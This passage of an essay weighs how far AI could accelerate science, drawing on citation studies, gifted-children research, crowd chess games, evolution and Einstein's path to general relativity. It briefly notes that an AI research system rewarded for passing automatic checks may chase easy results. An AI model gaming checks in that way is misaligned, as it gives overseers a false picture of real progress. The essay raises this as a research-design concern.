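The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the new contributors came from other fields, and they worked on the subfield's main topics but drew on different literature. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used grants or journals to keep outsiders away, and think outsiders didn't want to challenge the stars. After a star's death, though, fewer outsiders entered if the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars keep their position "a bit too long".

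Citations measure attention, not truth, and other sciences may work differently. But if the figures are roughly right, they also suggest how much deference holds science back. Even the largest increase, 38 percent, is far smaller than the tenfold speed-up that AI leaders have predicted. Removing this obstacle would help, but deference can't be the main reason science is slow.

### More papers and less progress

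Narayanan and Kapoor think that science has slowed partly because researchers publish too much. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they write that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress has been constant or slowing. They doubt that a shortage of easy ideas explains this, because new fields such as genetics and computer science keep providing more. Scientists have limited attention, and when there are too many papers to read, they fall back on the ones everybody knows.

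Johan Chu and James Evans reported evidence for this in 2021, from 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that publish more papers each year, the same papers stay at the top of the citation rankings, and new ones rarely join them. This doesn't prove that crowding is the cause, because a field might have both many papers and a stable set of classics if it has already made its main discoveries.

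Careers also discourage risk. In a 2015 study, Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and Evans searched more than six million papers in biomedicine and chemistry for links between chemicals that nobody had reported before. More than 60 percent of the papers contained none. Papers with new links were more likely to become highly cited, but not by enough to make up for the risk of publishing nothing.

If reading and checking limit progress, AI that helps people write papers could slow it further. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth causes the delay. Suppose the 400 foresters write 400 papers a year and have time to check 100 of them properly. If AI lets them write 4,000 but they can still check only 100, the share they check falls from 25 percent to 2.5 percent, and a paper with a really new idea is a tenth as likely to get a careful reader.

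Some of the unchecked papers will be wrong. *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025), a submission to two US senators, reports errors in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. A common error was testing a model on its own training data, which makes it look more accurate than it is. None of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI led to a clinically useful tool. Other researchers often can't look for such mistakes because they don't have the data and code. A team examined 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share both, and found that 93 percent had not done so.

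Understanding may suffer as well. In the 1970s the mathematician William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, that colleagues advised students to avoid the subject. Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained. But mathematicians get credit for proving theorems, his papers were hard to follow, and soon few people understood the field. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI could have the same effect elsewhere by solving problems without improving anyone's understanding. They also worry that accurate predictions can keep a bad theory in use, as they did for Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy. This example is only half convincing, because a better theory often does lead to better predictions eventually. Copernicus's theory was simpler than Ptolemy's without being much more accurate, but Kepler's version of it, which replaced circles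 with ellipses, predicted the planets' positions far better.

One reader objected on the forum that AI leaders were predicting what future systems would do, while the essay was about the language models of July 2025. This is a fair reply to the complaints about faulty code, since a better model will make fewer mistakes and can look for other people's. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe AI tools that search papers for errors. If such tools let the foresters check ten times as many papers, the share would return to 25 percent. Reading and checking are mental work, so it isn't obvious why AI should speed up writing but not them. A bigger doubt is whether anyone will pay for the checking, because universities currently reward researchers for publishing.

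### Getting round the obstacles

Yudkowsky's general answer to all these arguments is that capable agents notice bottlenecks and deliberately try to get round them, often successfully. Otherwise, he argues, the world economy would have run out of wheat in the year 1200. Chollet answers that removing one bottleneck exposes another. His *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* gives communication between researchers as an example.

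Both points apply to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It got round an obstacle, since biologists had needed laborious experiments to find each shape. Blekhman quotes Hassabis's description of it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", but biology didn't advance by anything like a billion years, because knowing a protein's shape is only one step towards a medicine.

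Economic history is good evidence that people get around obstacles, but not that they do so quickly. The economy has typically grown by a few percent a year while they did. The Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that similar obstacles will keep AI progress closer to linear than explosive, even when AI models do much of the work of improving AI.

A faster method may also have to be checked against the slow one before anyone can rely on it. Suppose an AI system invents the sap test that might spare the foresters their four-year wait. The foresters would have to check its results against which seedlings survive, and that takes four years unless somebody has kept old samples. After that, they could test each new candidate in an afternoon. For the first four years the system would seem to have made no difference, and a forecaster who extended that trend would badly underestimate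 progress in the fifth.

### Which constraints would bind a society of AI researchers?

Imagine that AI systems replaced all 400 foresters. Some of the field's problems would vanish, others would remain, and a few might get worse.

| Constraint | Would it bind AI researchers? |
|---|---|
| Seedlings take four years | Yes, until they find a quicker test |
| Land, metal and instruments are scarce | Yes, though they might use them better or build more |
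| Newcomers need years of training | No, because developers can copy a trained model |
| Speech is slow | Much less, because software can exchange whole records |
| Outsiders avoid challenging a star | Probably not for social reasons |
| Careers reward publishing | Only if developers reward something similar |
| Regulators must approve the results | Yes, for as long as people require it |

In Henrich's model, perfect copies lose no skill, so α is zero. But copies of a single AI model may also resemble each other so closely that β is small. If β were 0.1, a million copies would gain 1.4 points per generation, less than the 2.0 points that the 400 human foresters would gain. A generation of software might last a day instead of decades, though, so the copies could still be far ahead within a year. Developers could also increase β by training different models.

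The outsiders in Azoulay's study succeeded after bringing in literature that the field had neglected. Copies of one model are all trained on the same text, so they may all favour a famous scientist's views even without any fear of contradicting that scientist. They may also make the same mistake and fail to catch it when they check each other's work. Strevens's iron rule keeps human scientists measuring by giving them the prospect of winning an argument, and AI systems doing research could perhaps do without that incentive. But they would need the rule's protection against error more than human scientists do, unless somebody had shown that their judgement was reliable without it.

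Whether AI systems doing research would chase easy results depends on how developers train them. Rewarding a system whenever its answer passes an automatic check gives it much the same incentive that universities give a scientist who needs publications. Developers could change this more easily than universities can change how they hire, but they would first need a way to recognise progress sooner than people have in the past.

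Approvals are different because people, not the AIs doing the research, decide whether to remove them. A government could let AI foresters plant a new tree variety across the country before any human expert understood why it resisted the fungus. That would save time, but if all the copies of the AI had made the same mistake, people might not notice until the trees died.

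## What differences between people and between species show

The four views differ on how much more a cleverer researcher would discover. Some evidence comes from existing differences. People vary in ability, some fields have far more researchers than others, and humans achieve far more than chimpanzees.

### Why geniuses have not taken over the world

Chollet argued in his 2017 essay that if the brain determined what a person could achieve, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and would take over the world, but in practice they don't. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

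The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom MIRI's reply quotes, responded by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. They are good examples of people who achieved far more than others, but Chollet could answer that most people with very high IQs are little known.

Chollet expects achievement to be proportional to intelligence, but IQ scores only rank people, so they can't show how many times more intelligent one person is than another. Test makers set the average at 100 and fit the scores to a bell curve, so that about one person in 44 scores above 130 and one in 30,000 above 160. A score of 160 doesn't mean that someone is 1.6 times as intelligent as the average person, just as being the fastest runner in a town of 30,000 doesn't show how much faster someone is than the others. We therefore can't calculate from an IQ of 160 how much Chollet should expect a person to achieve.

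Yudkowsky answers in the same reply that even the greatest geniuses had nearly the same brain as everyone else. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. It also can't have contained much new machinery, because children get a random mixture of their parents' genes. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand (0.5^10) would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the separate genes. Complex abilities therefore develop only from parts that nearly everyone has. If this is right, we can't infer from the achievements of the cleverest people what a very different mind could do.

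If small differences between similar brains produce large differences in discovery, a far better brain might discover much more. If they produce hardly any, Chollet's view looks more plausible.

### Gifted children as adults

Psychologists at Vanderbilt University have followed thousands of gifted American children into adulthood. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) studied 1,586 people in the top 1 percent of ability. All had taken the mathematics part of the SAT, a test for American college applicants, by the age of 13. A test meant for older students separates children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age. The top 1 percent starts at an IQ of about 135 and covers more than a third of the whole range of ability.

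More than 25 years later, Park and colleagues checked who had at least one patent or scientific publication. Among people with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, the share with a patent or publication rose with the early score.

This is good evidence against the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering once someone is clever enough. Comparing people with the same level of degree also rules out the simplest alternative, that high scorers publish more only because more of them get doctorates. But children with high scores may also have had richer parents, better schools or more interest in mathematics, and a doctorate from a leading laboratory brings more opportunities than one from elsewhere.

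Other studies of gifted children show that much else matters. *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences* (Park, 2007) followed 2,409 people and found that total SAT score helped to predict creative achievement, while the gap between mathematical and verbal scores helped to predict whether that achievement would be literary or scientific. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) used both preferences and abilities to predict what kind of job people would have at 33.

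In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01 percent on a test before age 13 with 586 graduate students in leading American mathematics, engineering and physical science programmes. By their mid-thirties the two groups were about equally successful, so the childhood test identified future high achievers about as well as years of university selection did. However, the graduate students reached that level without being chosen for a one-in-10,000 score, presumably helped by training and a strong interest in their subject.

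Chollet is right that most gifted people don't transform the world, though many have impressive careers. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) report that 44 percent of an earlier gifted sample had earned doctorates, but only 15 percent held a patent and only 7.5 percent had tenure at a research-intensive university.

None of these figures measures how much more science we would get from smarter scientists. Counting people with at least one patent treats a minor improvement to a hinge the same as the transistor. Some of the advantage also comes from competition for resources. If the ablest forester gets the best land and the biggest budget, that forester will find more resistant trees than the others, but making all 400 foresters as able would not give each of them the best land. The figures could also understate the benefit of ability, because colleagues can use an able forester's findings to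 produce more themselves.

### More minds or better ones

Research effort has grown many times over since the 1930s without a matching rise in progress. The growth came from adding people much like the existing researchers, not from making researchers faster or better. Some people overlook this distinction when they cite this history as evidence that more intelligence of any kind would make little difference.

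*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that the difference between having more thinkers and having faster thinkers depends on whether the steps of a problem must be done in order. For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody discovered electricity. Suppose a forestry problem takes twelve month-long steps of reasoning, each building on the last. Twelve foresters working together would need a year, the same as one forester working alone, but a forester who thinks twice as fast would need only six months.

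Yudkowsky points out that many laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. He argues that thinking must limit progress in those laboratories more than equipment does. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute of their instruments' time, so faster thinkers would mostly spend longer waiting. The argument is weaker for biology, where cells may still be growing in a laboratory that has closed for the night.

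Better minds differ from more minds in another way. Some problems depend on the best person working on them more than on the total effort, and the best person in a group improves slowly as the group grows. If IQ follows a bell curve, the highest score in a randomly chosen group is, on average:

| People in the group | Highest IQ, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 158 |

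Going from 1,000 people to 10,000 adds only nine points. The real gain from expanding a field could be even smaller, because universities don't recruit at random. If they already hire the most able applicants, the extra researchers will be less able on average. Progress per researcher would then fall even if ideas were no harder to find.

The consequences for AI depend on why adding researchers helps so little. If ideas are getting harder to find, or if discoveries have to come in order, a million copies of an AI researcher will face the same problem. Yudkowsky puts more weight on problems with human organisations. For example, he suggests that a group may have room for only one to five "heroes", after which other talented people sense that there is no status left to win. He admits that this mechanism isn't very plausible and that the sociology of science is not his field. But if he is right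 about organisations in general, AI systems could gain more from numbers than people do.

### One champion against a crowd

Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the World is a rare direct comparison between one very good mind and many ordinary ones. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. More than 50,000 people took part against him, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky estimates that the voters together had around 10,000 times as many connections between neurons as Kasparov did.

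The crowd played far better than its strongest members could have alone. Numbers helped, but much of the improvement came from organisation. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old expert who advised the crowd, kept a shared record of possible lines of play and updated it with other people's suggestions and refutations. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

The game is weaker evidence than it first appears. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's forum, so he knew their plans while they didn't know his. Other games between champions and crowds have had mixed results.

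| Year | Champion | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Anatoly Karpov | Internet voters | Karpov won |
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | More than 50,000 people | Kasparov won |
| 2002 | Magnus Carlsen, aged 11 | Players on a Norwegian news site | Draw |
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | Players from Norway | Carlsen won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | About 70,000 people | Anand won |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | More than 143,000 people | Draw |

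The 2025 game lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* (TarjeiJS) reports that five coaches advised the crowd, which cast 508,000 votes and posted more than 30,000 comments. The crowd nearly lost the game on the fifth move, when 35 percent voted for a blunder that would have given away a piece and a better move won by only 700 votes. Later the players became more organised and began to watch for popular moves that might lose the game.

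So a well-organised crowd can match the best player in the world, though Kasparov's win had seemed to suggest otherwise. It still took 143,000 people to draw with Carlsen. But the crowd might have been better than Carlsen and still only drawn, since very strong players often can't beat a careful opponent.

Chess programs show that a better method can make up for having much less computing power. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Rybka 3, a program from the 2000s, played far better than Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations a second. He roughly estimates that a brain performs more than three million times as many. Kasparov's brain did not evolve to play chess, and could use only a little of its power for the game. Scientists' brains may be similarly inefficient at science, but we can't infer from chess how inefficient they are.

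### Humans and chimpanzees

The range of ability within one species can be a poor guide to what another species can do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but humans have reached the Moon. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky asks anyone who thinks superhuman intelligence would achieve little to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to humans and chimpanzees. The two species share about 95 percent of their genetic material, and the human brain looks much like a chimpanzee brain but is about four times the size. A fairly small change in design apparently made a huge difference in what the species could achieve.

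The comparison between humans and chimpanzees refutes any argument that no mind could greatly outperform the best humans because no human does. It is less useful for predicting how much a better mind would discover, because humans also far outnumber chimpanzees and can talk and write. The more of the gap we attribute to language and population size, the less we can attribute to better individual brains.

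### What growing brains imply

Yudkowsky also argues from the fossil record that extra intelligence kept improving reproductive success as human ancestors became cleverer. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to, say, fighting disease. If a little more energy helped the immune system more than it helped the brain, natural selection would favour individuals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems. Over time, the last unit of energy should therefore add about the same amount to reproductive success in either place.

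Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy. If the animal is already clever enough to outwit a deer and gains nothing from being cleverer, its descendants should evolve smaller brains and save the energy. Similarly, when people buy more efficient light bulbs for a room that is already bright enough, their electricity bill falls. But if cheaper light leads people to light many more rooms, the bill can rise, which economists call the *Jevons paradox*.

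The brains of human ancestors grew about fourfold over some five million years, so the benefit of a larger brain must have increased as brains became better designed.

The next part of the argument uses population genetics. If a mutation gives its bearers a fitness advantage s, meaning that they leave on average 1 + s times as many descendants, then

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

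where N is the size of the population. For a population of 500,000 and generations of 25 years, the results are:

| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

A mutation with a tenth of the benefit is ten times less likely to spread and takes ten times as long. If each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the one before, brain evolution would have nearly stopped. Instead, evolution took about 3.2 million years to go from *Australopithecus*, an early ancestor with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky concludes that the benefits of better brains did not fall off sharply.

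This conclusion is reasonable for reproductive fitness, but fitness differs from the ability to make discoveries. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann had only one child. Brains might have grown because clever individuals won more allies or mates, and in such contests being slightly cleverer than a rival can bring a large reward. Yudkowsky accepts that competition for mates could have inflated the returns to intelligence in this way. Brains also stopped growing long ago, and Neanderthals may have had larger ones than living people. This could be because babies with large heads are difficult to deliver, or because the benefits of a larger brain no longer outweighed the drawbacks. Brains reached their modern size hundreds of thousands of years before organised science, so organised science cannot have driven their growth.

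Yudkowsky adds that if returns on bigger brains had fallen sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Millions of species are poisonous, for instance, and none is far ahead of the rest. The forum essay *Limits to Learning* argues instead that humans were the first to accumulate culture, and then advanced so fast that no other species had time to follow. This explanation doesn't assume any particular return on bigger brains.

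### Did culture make the difference?

Pope (2023), an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that culture explains most of humans' leap in ability over other animals. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans also teach their children some of what they have learned.

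Pope roughly estimates how much faster culture advances than genes. If a brain updates what it knows twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The inputs are guesses, and an update to a brain isn't really the same as a change in the genes. But even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, culture would still be about a hundred times faster. On this account, human ancestors got steadily cleverer for a long time with little visible progress, then advanced quickly once they could keep what they learned from one generation to the next.

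To see how strong this reply is, suppose as a simple model that each generation makes *a* discoveries and passes on a share *r* of everything it knows. The number of things known eventually settles at a / (1 − r).

| Discoveries per generation | Share passed on | Things known in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 20 | 0% | 20 |
| 10 | 90% | 100 |
| 10 | 99% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 99% | 2,000 |

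In the model, a species that passes on 99 percent of its knowledge knows a hundred times as much as one that passes on none, even if its members are no cleverer. So Pope could be right that we can learn little about individual intelligence from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. But making twice as many discoveries per generation doubles what a species knows, whatever share it passes on, so better thinkers are no less useful if culture explains the gap.

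*Limits to Learning* goes further than Pope and puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". Its examples show how much people depend on knowledge passed down to them. European explorers starved in the Arctic, where the Inuit knew how to build igloos and hunt the local animals. Romans used clumsy numerals for centuries, although they were presumably as intelligent as the people who later adopted better ones. The essay also offers a choice between an IQ of 200 and every research paper from the next fifty years, and most scientists would surely take the papers. But this compares one improved mind with the work of millions of researchers, and it leaves open how long a world of people with IQs of 200 would take to write those papers.

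The essay's claim about chimpanzees is much less convincing. If chimpanzees lacked only access to culture, those with human teachers should do far better than they do. Sotala cites Bostrom's point that animals don't reach human abilities even when people train them intensively. The essay attributes this to an instinct to imitate, which humans have and other animals mostly lack. But an instinct that lets children learn algebra is itself an important difference between brains. Culture and the ability to absorb it probably developed together, so there may be no correct way to divide the credit between them.

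People who expect a sudden jump in AI abilities often cite the human leap as a precedent. Pope replies that evolution wasted almost everything animals learned, and that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into training one large model and train it on human culture from the start. Each new model also uses far more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of earlier training would help much less than culture helped humans.

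Under the model, an AI system has already inherited much of what humans have written down and can't make the same leap again, so further progress depends on how fast it can add its own discoveries. AI can go beyond what people already know, and AI systems have since proved theorems that people had long failed to prove. Pope thinks AI could still speed up quickly, either by doing AI research or by collecting its own data. For example, a system trying to improve at bioengineering might run and analyse experiments much faster than human scientists. But he expects the change to be less abrupt than the human one.

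Yudkowsky considered a similar argument in 2013. He accepts that humans may have crossed an important threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, but doubts that such a young species is already most of the way past it. For instance, people still can't copy a skill from one brain to another. He also asks why the printing press made so much difference thousands of years later if speech was the one great threshold. This is a fair objection to the idea that all the large gains lie in the past. But AI systems can already copy skills, so it is unclear how much of that gain remains for them.

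### What AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017

DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo on a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design, taught itself Go in three days. MIRI argues in its reply that even the most talented person could not reinvent the game alone and then beat a low-ranked professional.

AlphaGo Zero's success in 2017 showed that the best human Go players could be close to one another in skill without being close to the limit of what is possible. Over centuries of play, champions had been only a little better than their nearest rivals, and generations of study had brought gradual improvement. Someone might have concluded from this that the best players were close to perfect, but this kind of evidence is unreliable.

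Whether science is like Go depends largely on feedback, which human experts also need in order to improve. In a paper that Sotala describes, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that a subject must also have stable patterns before anyone should trust an expert's intuition about it. Firefighting and medicine have fairly stable patterns, but the future prices of individual shares have almost none. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) reviewed many studies and likewise found that practice improves performance more in predictable activities.

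Go meets these conditions almost perfectly. A single game is weak evidence of whether a particular move was good, but a program can play thousands more the same day. *Limits to Learning* points out that AlphaGo Zero could make as much training data as it needed, so only the size of the model limited how good it became. The foresters would need nearly 400 seedlings of each variety to have a good chance of distinguishing a 60 percent survival rate from a 50 percent one, and they would wait four years for the result.

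Some fields allow much faster tests than forestry does. A computer can check a mathematician's formal proof in minutes, and engineers can test many designs in a reliable simulation. In such fields, an AI system can practise much as AlphaGo Zero did. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between learning Go and learning to do science, and he may be right. But a simulated forest is useful for practice only if somebody already knows how the fungus kills the trees, which is what the foresters are trying to find out.

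## How far better reasoning can replace experiments

The foresters can't practise on a simulated forest until somebody knows how the fungus kills trees, but their records might already contain the answer. For most scientific discoveries, it is similarly unclear whether they came late because scientists lacked evidence or because they hadn't thought enough about the evidence they had. Yudkowsky thinks a lack of thought explains far more of the delay than scientists believe.

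### What a bit of evidence does

Suppose the foresters have 1,024 varieties and know that exactly one resists the fungus. They search the library, and each useful fact they find rules out half of the remaining varieties. One fact might be that resistant trees never have smooth bark, another that they come from wet valleys. A fact that halves the list provides one bit of evidence.

| Bits of evidence | Varieties left | Chance that one picked from the list is right |
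|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 64 | 1.6% |
| 7 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |

Most of the evidence goes into narrowing the list, as with finding the law of nature among 4 billion equations. It takes nine of the ten bits to reduce the list to two candidates.

Planting is a poor way to start the search. If the foresters plant one variety chosen at random from 1,024, the seedlings will almost certainly die, and after four years the foresters will have ruled out only one variety. On average, the result provides about 0.01 bits of information. When only two varieties are left, planting one provides a full bit. Reading first to narrow the list to two therefore makes the same four-year experiment about ninety times as informative.

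The example is optimistic because it assumes that the right answer is on the list and that the library contains ten useful facts. If nobody has thought of the right explanation, we can't use evidence to select it, and a fact that appears in five books still provides only one bit of information.

Real problems have longer lists. In *Einstein’s Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates that picking the right answer out of 100 million takes about 27 bits.

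### Einstein in the armchair

Yudkowsky's main historical example is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to Read the Sequences' *Einstein's Speed*, Einstein had almost no experimental data except an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts by 43 seconds of arc (about 0.012 degrees) per century more than Newton's theory can explain.

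Einstein reasoned from principles that the known laws of physics seemed to share. One was that nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving. Einstein thought that they also couldn't tell whether the room was at rest in a gravitational field or accelerating through empty space, which would explain why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. In the finished theory, mass curves space and time, and planets follow the straightest possible paths. Yudkowsky says Einstein had learned "the alphabet in which physics was written", and so needed to consider far fewer possible laws.

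He also imagines other Earths where physicists kept Newton's theory and added one correction for Mercury, another for clocks in aeroplanes, and so on, until somebody unified the corrections into a single theory decades later. Those physicists would insist that nobody could have found that theory with less data.

Yudkowsky also wrote, wrongly, that Einstein arrived at general relativity without making any mistake that needed further evidence to correct. Aaronson pointed out the error in the comments on *Einstein's Speed*, and Yudkowsky agreed.

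In his Zurich notebook, Einstein checked a series of candidate equations against a list of requirements, and by the end of 1912 he had considered one resembling the final version of general relativity, according to *Genesis of general relativity* (2012). *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011) concludes that he missed the finished theory "within a hair's breadth". He rejected the right equations because he wrongly believed they disagreed with Newton's theory where gravity is weak. The historian John Norton calls this "just a bizarre mistake" in Quanta Magazine's *How Einstein Lost His Bearings, and With Them, General Relativity* (2018). In 1913 Einstein published a different theory, which historians call the *Entwurf* (German for "outline").

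That summer he and his friend Michele Besso worked out what the *Entwurf* theory implied for Mercury, a calculation Weinstein (2022) follows in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*. They first got 1,821 seconds of arc per century, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and the effect depends on the square of its mass. The corrected answer was 18, less than half of the observed 43. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, ask why Einstein didn't then drop the theory, as the philosopher Karl Popper's rules for science would require. He kept quiet about the result, and when the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita criticised the theory in spring 1915, Einstein replied that he was now even more convinced of it.

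In autumn 1915, Einstein redid an old calculation about rotation and found that he had got it wrong in 1913. *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity* describes how he then went back to the candidate field equations he had considered in 1912. In November, the new theory gave 43 arcseconds per century for the advance of Mercury's perihelion. *From the Berlin "ENTWURF" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor I* (2012) quotes a letter from later that month in which he lists the *Entwurf* theory's wrong figure for Mercury among his reasons for giving up that theory.

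So evidence did help to bring Einstein back. But astronomers had had that evidence for more than half a century, and errors in reasoning and arithmetic caused his delay. Someone who made no such errors could have reached the theory about three years earlier without any new observations. This history undermines Yudkowsky's portrait of Einstein but supports his view that scientists could learn more from the evidence they have.

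Thought alone could also do little to choose between rival theories. In 1913 the physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that was simpler than Einstein's theory of the same year, known as the *Entwurf*. Neither theory explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and no observation available at the time favoured one over the other. Nordström's theory predicted that starlight passing the Sun would not bend, while the *Entwurf* predicted that it would bend by 0.83 seconds of arc. The correct theory, general relativity, gives about 1.7, so one good photograph of an eclipse before 1915 would have counted against both. Several expeditions tried to get one and failed.

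The economist Robin Hanson doubts that Einstein's success shows he had good reason to be sure. When a journalist asked what he would do if the 1919 eclipse contradicted his theory, Einstein answered, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord." In reply to Yudkowsky's account of this exchange, Hanson wrote that most theorists who think they are right are wrong, and that Einstein may have been lucky. If the evidence leaves 100 candidate theories, and 1,000 physicists each pick one at random and defend it with total confidence, about ten of them will be right, and people will remember only those ten.

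Yudkowsky answers that Einstein was right several times in a row. Picking the right option out of 100 by luck twice would be a one-in-10,000 event, so luck can't be the whole explanation. But this counts only Einstein's successes, and he was also sure of the *Entwurf* theory in spring 1915, which was wrong. His confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether he was right. Yudkowsky himself warns that history records whoever reached the right answer first on the least evidence, and that armchair reasoning has often failed.

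### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky makes the much bolder claim in *That Alien Message* that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his evidence. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that encodes about 4.2 million bits over a month and a half. People work out that the message may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Two more pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the time the last one comes, physicists have a fairly good theory of how things move there. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame of a falling apple.

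A story can't be evidence for this, because its author decides which guesses succeed. Progress in the story also depends more on data than the moral suggests. The first picture leaves two main theories, and brilliant people think for ten years without settling which is right. The second picture eliminates one of them almost at once, and the third forces a major change to the equations.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a post by a computational physicist, answers the claim about the apple. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples doesn't show this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, with no other force on them, would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder than they attract each other. The video would look the same if the camera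 were in an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled on everything above it. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out draughts when he measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory. The physicist then reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with two programs that contain neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

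Commenters replied that Einstein's equation is short, so a mind fluent in the mathematics might find it as natural as Newton's. This supports Yudkowsky's claim as written, which was only that the mind would be considering the theory. But a mind can't rely on one hypothesis when many others fit the evidence equally well. Watching for longer wouldn't help much, because the 2,001st frame adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

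How much anyone can learn from a few observations depends on what they already know. In 1801 astronomers saw the dwarf planet Ceres for a few weeks and then lost it in the Sun's glare. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss correctly calculated where it would reappear. Those few weeks of observations were enough because he knew from Kepler's and Newton's laws that the orbit had to be very nearly an ellipse.

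Other facts cannot be worked out from the evidence at hand. Neutrinos are particles that pass through most matter without effect, and for decades nobody knew whether they had any mass. Physicists learned that they do by detecting that neutrinos change from one type to another in flight, which would be impossible if they had no mass. Before then, a brilliant theorist could have suspected that neutrinos have mass but could not have known it.

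Good reasoning from incomplete evidence can also favour the wrong answer. In 1680 people knew that a candle in a closed jar soon goes out, and they could see that burning things give off smoke. The idea that burning releases a substance, which chemists later called phlogiston, explained both facts at least as simply as the correct idea that burning takes something from the air. Careful weighing counted against phlogiston by showing that some metals get heavier as they burn. An ideal reasoner in 1680 might well have favoured phlogiston, and would have needed such measurements to change its mind.

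### Six ways to save an experiment

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more practical case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster would not progress a thousand times faster, because it would still have to wait for results. Amdahl's law, a formula for the total gain when only part of a process speeds up, describes this limit. But they list six ways thought can reduce the waiting. Some of the examples here come from the supplement, and the rest come from the foresters.

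| Way to save experiments | Example |
|---|---|
| Find the answer in existing observations | AI systems learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation |
| Find a faster test that is just as reliable | The foresters test a drop of sap instead of waiting four years |
| Run many quick but unreliable tests | The foresters test 25 leaves from each variety |
| Test many things at once and untangle the results | The foresters mix sap from hundreds of varieties |
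| Build something that experiments faster | A laboratory makes one bacterium that produces a whole set of drugs |
| Prepare for every likely answer and skip the test | Engineers give satellites clock settings with and without Einstein's correction |

Suppose a test on one leaf takes a week and gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. If foresters test 25 leaves in the same week and go with the majority, they will be right about 98 percent of the time, but only if the errors are independent. A dry summer that caused a wrong result on one leaf would probably cause it on all 25.

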